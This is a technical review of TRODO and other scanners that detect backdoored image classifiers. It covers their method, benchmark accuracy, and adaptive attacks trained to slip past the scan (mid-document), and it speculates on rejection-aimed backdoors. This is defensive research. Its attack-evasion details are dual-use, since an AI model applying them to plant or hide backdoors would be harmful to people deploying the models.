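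Tests on ordinary backdoors that make a model mistake each class for a different one provide some evidence of this weakness. Mirzaei and colleagues found that MM-BD's accuracy fell from 79.3% for backdoors with one target to 48.7% for these. Neural Cleanse's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.1%, but the 23.1% is hard to believe. Half of the models were clean, so an accuracy that low would require false alarms on at least 54% of the clean ones, although the researchers had set the scanner to aim for a 5% false alarm rate.

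*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* tested both scanners on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models with 12 network designs. MM-BD caught 38.7% of the backdoors and flagged 21.4% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 13.8% of the clean models. Its reported detection rate is 45.3%, but the results for the four datasets add up to 58.3%. With either figure, Neural Cleanse did better than MM-BD, the opposite of what Mirzaei and colleagues found. A scanner's accuracy evidently depends a lot on who builds the benchmark.

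### How TRODO searches for blind spots

TRODO builds on the finding that triggers make backdoored classifiers confident even about pictures of noise. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so TRODO looks for small changes to unfamiliar images that have the same effect. If such changes raise the model's confidence much more than they would in a clean model, the model probably has blind spots, regions where it takes outliers for inliers. The scan works as follows:

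1. The defender makes outliers by stretching, rotating and cutting up clean images of the known classes, with the three distortions in random order. A defender without such images applies the same distortions to Tiny ImageNet. This version is called TRODO-Zero.
2. The model scores each outlier xᵢ by MSP.
3. Ten gradient steps change the outlier into xᵢ*, raising MSP as far as possible while the total change stays within a limit ε.
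4. The signature is the average rise over all N outliers:

   S(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ [MSP(xᵢ*) − MSP(xᵢ)]

5. The defender flags the model if the signature exceeds a threshold.

The scan works best with outliers that resemble the training data. For models trained on CIFAR-10, TRODO classified 96.8% of models correctly when the outliers came from STL-10, a collection of similar photographs, but 78.7% when they came from the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it was more accurate with Fashion-MNIST (94.6%) than with STL-10 (70.9%).

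The defender derives both settings from a surrogate, a clean model trained with the same network design as the model being scanned. The limit ε is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average MSP on the outliers from about 1/K to 0.5, where K is the number of classes. To set the threshold, the defender takes 50 of the surrogate's scores, converts each score S (a rise in MSP) to −log(1 − S), and fits a normal distribution to the results. The threshold is set so that the largest of 50 converted scores from this distribution would fall below it 95% of the time, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. For ResNet-18, the threshold is 1.15, which corresponds to a rise in MSP of 0.68.

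These scores for two ten-class models are invented:

| Outlier | Clean model: before, after | Rise | Backdoored model: before, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.20, 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.12, 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13, 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.18, 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.21, 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.33 | | 0.76 |

The clean model's signature of 0.33 converts to 0.40, well below the threshold of 1.15. The backdoored model's 0.76 converts to 1.43, which is above the threshold, so the defender flags it. The two models have almost the same scores before the change, and a test on ordinary outliers would not distinguish them.

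The paper's pseudocode omits the conversion and compares the plain average rise with the threshold. An average rise can never reach the ResNet-18 threshold of 1.15, so a ResNet-18 scanner that follows the pseudocode would label every model clean.

The threshold also has a statistical weakness. As Mirzaei and colleagues describe it, the 50 scores come from different images on one surrogate. A defender needs to know how much the signature varies between clean models, which could be more or less than it varies between images. The 95% figure therefore doesn't guarantee that only 5% of clean models will trigger an alarm. Training several clean models from different random starts and comparing their signatures would give a better threshold but require more computation.

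### The benchmark results

Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on classifiers for five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs (GTSRB) and public figures (PubFig). They planted backdoors with eight attacks, including BadNets. Each dataset has one set of models whose backdoors send every class to a single target and another set whose backdoors send each class to a different target. Each set contains 160 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each attack, 320 in total.

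The tests were also repeated on models from an attacker who applies adversarial training to the poisoned data. This training can remove the signs that older scanners rely on. The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-18.

| Targets | Training | TRODO, some clean images | TRODO-Zero, no clean images | Best other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ordinary | 90.7% | 79.4% | 79.3% (MM-BD) |
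| One | adversarial | 87.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% (FreeEagle) |
| Several | ordinary | 87.5% | 79.2% | 76.1% (UMD) |
| Several | adversarial | 86.1% | 78.8% | 57.7% (UMD) |

The fairest comparison for TRODO-Zero is with MM-BD, since neither uses clean images of the known classes. The two are level on ordinary backdoors with one target, but TRODO-Zero hardly gets worse in the other three settings, while MM-BD falls to between 37% and 62%. Mirzaei and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a classifier resist perturbations of familiar images but not of unfamiliar ones. They put TRODO's lead on adversarially trained models at 24.8 points, but including FreeEagle, a scanner that checks for a class with unusually high probabilities, reduces the lead to 15.0 points.

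The amount of poisoned data had little effect on TRODO's accuracy. With 1% of the training data poisoned instead of the usual 10%, its accuracy on backdoors with one target was 88.8%. The kind of attack and the network design mattered more. Accuracy fell to 68.1% for one attack on MNIST that makes a separate trigger for every image, and averaged 82.8% on vision transformers.

A confidence target of 0.5, which fixes ε, gave the highest accuracy on four of the five datasets, but accuracy varied erratically at other targets. On CIFAR-10, it was 79.7% with a target of 0.3, 91.0% with 0.5, 81.0% with 0.6 and 87.5% with 0.7. Repeated runs at the default setting varied by only one or two points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of ten. If the researchers chose 0.5 after seeing such results, 90.7% overstates the accuracy to expect on a new set of models.

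TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, is a tougher test. Nearly half of its models have backdoors. K-Arm, the strongest competing method, searches for triggers as Neural Cleanse does but spends most of its time on the most promising classes.

| TrojAI round | TRODO | K-Arm | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
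| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| 11 | 61.3% | not available | 51.3% |

Mirzaei and colleagues claim that TRODO is much more accurate and much faster than earlier scanners. The speed claim holds, since TRODO took about 2 to 3 minutes per model in the first five rounds and K-Arm took between 4 and 29. But K-Arm was more accurate in three of those rounds, and in round 11, the latest one tested, TRODO was only about 11 points better than guessing.

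### Attackers who expect the scan

An attacker who knows how TRODO works could train a model to pass it. Mirzaei and colleagues tried two such adaptive attacks. One trains the classifier to be about equally confident about known and unknown images, so the scores of unknown images start high and have little room to rise. TRODO's accuracy on backdoors with one target fell from 90.7% to 85.3%.

A customer who needs the model to reject unknown inputs has extra protection against this attack, because a classifier that is equally confident about every input cannot separate inliers from outliers. Its AUC on clean images would be close to 50%.

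The other adaptive attack trains the model to give an outlier similar scores before and after the perturbation. It barely changed the defence's accuracy on backdoors with one target (87.1%) but lowered it from 87.5% to 75.9% on those with several. The printed formula for this attack has the wrong sign and would drive the two scores apart, though this may only be a misprint, since accuracy did fall. The results also omit how often the backdoors still worked after the extra training. If many had stopped working, the attack would be less effective than the drop in accuracy suggests. The defence's own designers devised these attacks, so a determined outsider might find a stronger one.

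### Backdoors aimed at rejection

All eight attacks in the benchmark make the model give a wrong label. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of TRODO on BATOD or any other backdoor aimed at rejection, so we can only infer from the method how well it would work against such backdoors.

In-triggers should create the kind of blind spot that TRODO looks for, because they train the model to be confident about images that show nothing familiar. Since BATOD and TRODO both make outliers by distorting known images, a TRODO scan would search close to where the attack changed the model. For the same reason, detecting BATOD would be weak evidence that TRODO could detect in-triggers trained on quite different outliers, such as real photographs of sofas.

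The size of the trigger could also matter. For ResNet-18, ε is about 0.048, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 sticker that shifts each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 has a length of 2.6, more than fifty times ε, so TRODO's search cannot rebuild it. The search probably detects a general sensitivity that the poisoning leaves in the model, and in Mirzaei and colleagues' theory this sensitivity grows with the size of the trigger. A faint pattern that shifts every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255, the limit for BATOD's out-triggers, has a length of only 0.87. If the in-triggers are equally faint, they may leave less sensitivity than a sticker does.

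Running TRODO on BATOD's models could also give some evidence of whether the poisoning matters to that attack. If the poisoned models had much higher signatures than clean ones, the poisoning must have changed how they treat outliers. Similar signatures would be harder to interpret, since TRODO might have missed a change.

Out-triggers lower the model's confidence in known objects, and TRODO only measures rises on outliers. A defender could try the reverse scan, which starts from clean images of known objects, perturbs each one to lower MSP, and measures the average fall:

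D(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ [MSP(xᵢ) − MSP(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁻ is the perturbed image. A fall much larger than a clean surrogate's would be suspicious. This scan is untested. It needs clean images, so it has no equivalent of TRODO-Zero. It would also have to keep perturbations very small, because larger ones make clean detectors reject known objects too.

TRODO may miss a class that the model has absorbed through false labels. A street classifier trained on thousands of sofas labelled as road signs is confident about real sofas, but a scrambled picture of a car may be far from anything it learned from them. If the defender's outliers happened to include recognisable sofas, the model would score them highly from the start. Because TRODO subtracts the starting score, the rise would be small and the model would look cleaner. The defender should therefore also check the starting scores and investigate any kind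 of outlier that the model already accepts. LC-CSO is designed for absorbed classes, but *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* doesn't compare it with TRODO.

TRODO needs class probabilities, which a face-matching network doesn't return. For those systems, translating embeddings between two networks is the closer equivalent.

### Newer scanners

Direct comparisons between TRODO and later scanners are hard to find. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, published in May 2026, has one of the largest benchmarks, but TRODO is not among the seven scanners it compares with its own, DFBScanner. DFBScanner looks for a class whose final-layer weights are unusual, for example in their average or spread. It runs no images through the model and takes about a millisecond. In the test of 1,200 backdoored models, it caught 97.2% and flagged 1.0% of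 the clean ones. On the full set of 4,320, it caught the same share but flagged 4.2% of the clean models. Choosing the settings took another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, far more than most customers could train. DFBScanner might also miss an in-trigger spread evenly over all labels, because such a trigger could affect every class's weights about equally.

*DISTIL* (2025), which shares authors with TRODO, uses an image generator to search for triggers without clean training images. It searches over pairs of source and target classes, so it also assumes that the backdoor changes labels.

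Arazzi and Nocera train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to push the model towards each class in turn. If a backdoor already provides a shortcut to a class, the adapter should need only a small change that is well aligned with the existing weights. They do this once with clean images and once with synthetic ones. The two runs identified the same class for 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, and that class was the true target in 98.4% of those cases. This method also can't detect a backdoor that only lowers confidence, since such a backdoor creates no shortcut to a class.

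Scanners for object detectors also have many more combinations of objects and classes to search. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, against a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds because it first picks a few likely pairs of victim and target class. But in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, ODSCAN's accuracy was exactly 50% in every test on attacks that affect a whole scene. Those attacks differ from BATOD, but the results suggest that a scanner can fail badly when the backdoor doesn't fit the scanner's assumption about victims and targets.

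The search in *DeBackdoor* may be the easiest to adapt to rejection. Popovic and colleagues assume that the developer can run the model but not look inside it. Their program starts with a random trigger, changes it at random, and usually keeps changes that raise the attack success rate. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. They define success by the attacker's target label. A defender could instead measure the share of unknown images that the system accepts with the candidate trigger, which requires no target class. The defender would have to run the same search on a clean model for comparison, because some patterns raise confidence in any network. There appears to be no published test of this variant.

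### The cost of a wrong verdict

A false alarm may lead the customer to discard a good model, accuse an honest supplier or attempt a repair that lowers the model's accuracy. If the scan misses a backdoor, the customer puts a backdoored model into service and may also skip other checks because the scan found nothing.

TRODO's published results don't separate false alarms from missed backdoors. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, an accuracy of 90.7% could mean that the scanner catches every backdoor but flags 18.6% of clean models, or that it flags no clean models but misses 18.6% of the backdoors.

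The difference matters because backdoors are probably rare outside benchmarks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a sharing site have one, and the scanner classifies both clean and backdoored models correctly 90.7% of the time. It catches about nine of the ten but also flags about 92 clean models, so only about one in eleven flagged models has a backdoor. TRODO-Zero, at 79.4%, would flag about eight backdoored models and 204 clean ones, or about one backdoored model in every 27 flagged.

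A site that scans thousands of models might raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms, accepting more misses. A hospital choosing one model might lower it, since rejecting a good candidate does little harm if there are others. In both cases, a flag is a reason for further checks, such as asking the supplier for the training data and running the filters on it. Arazzi and Nocera's method limits the harm from a false alarm by leaving the model unchanged when the evidence for a backdoor is too weak. Even if the scanner finds nothing, a hospital that relies on the model to reject unsuitable medical scans should still test it on its own known and unknown images, because the scanner can detect only some kinds of backdoor.
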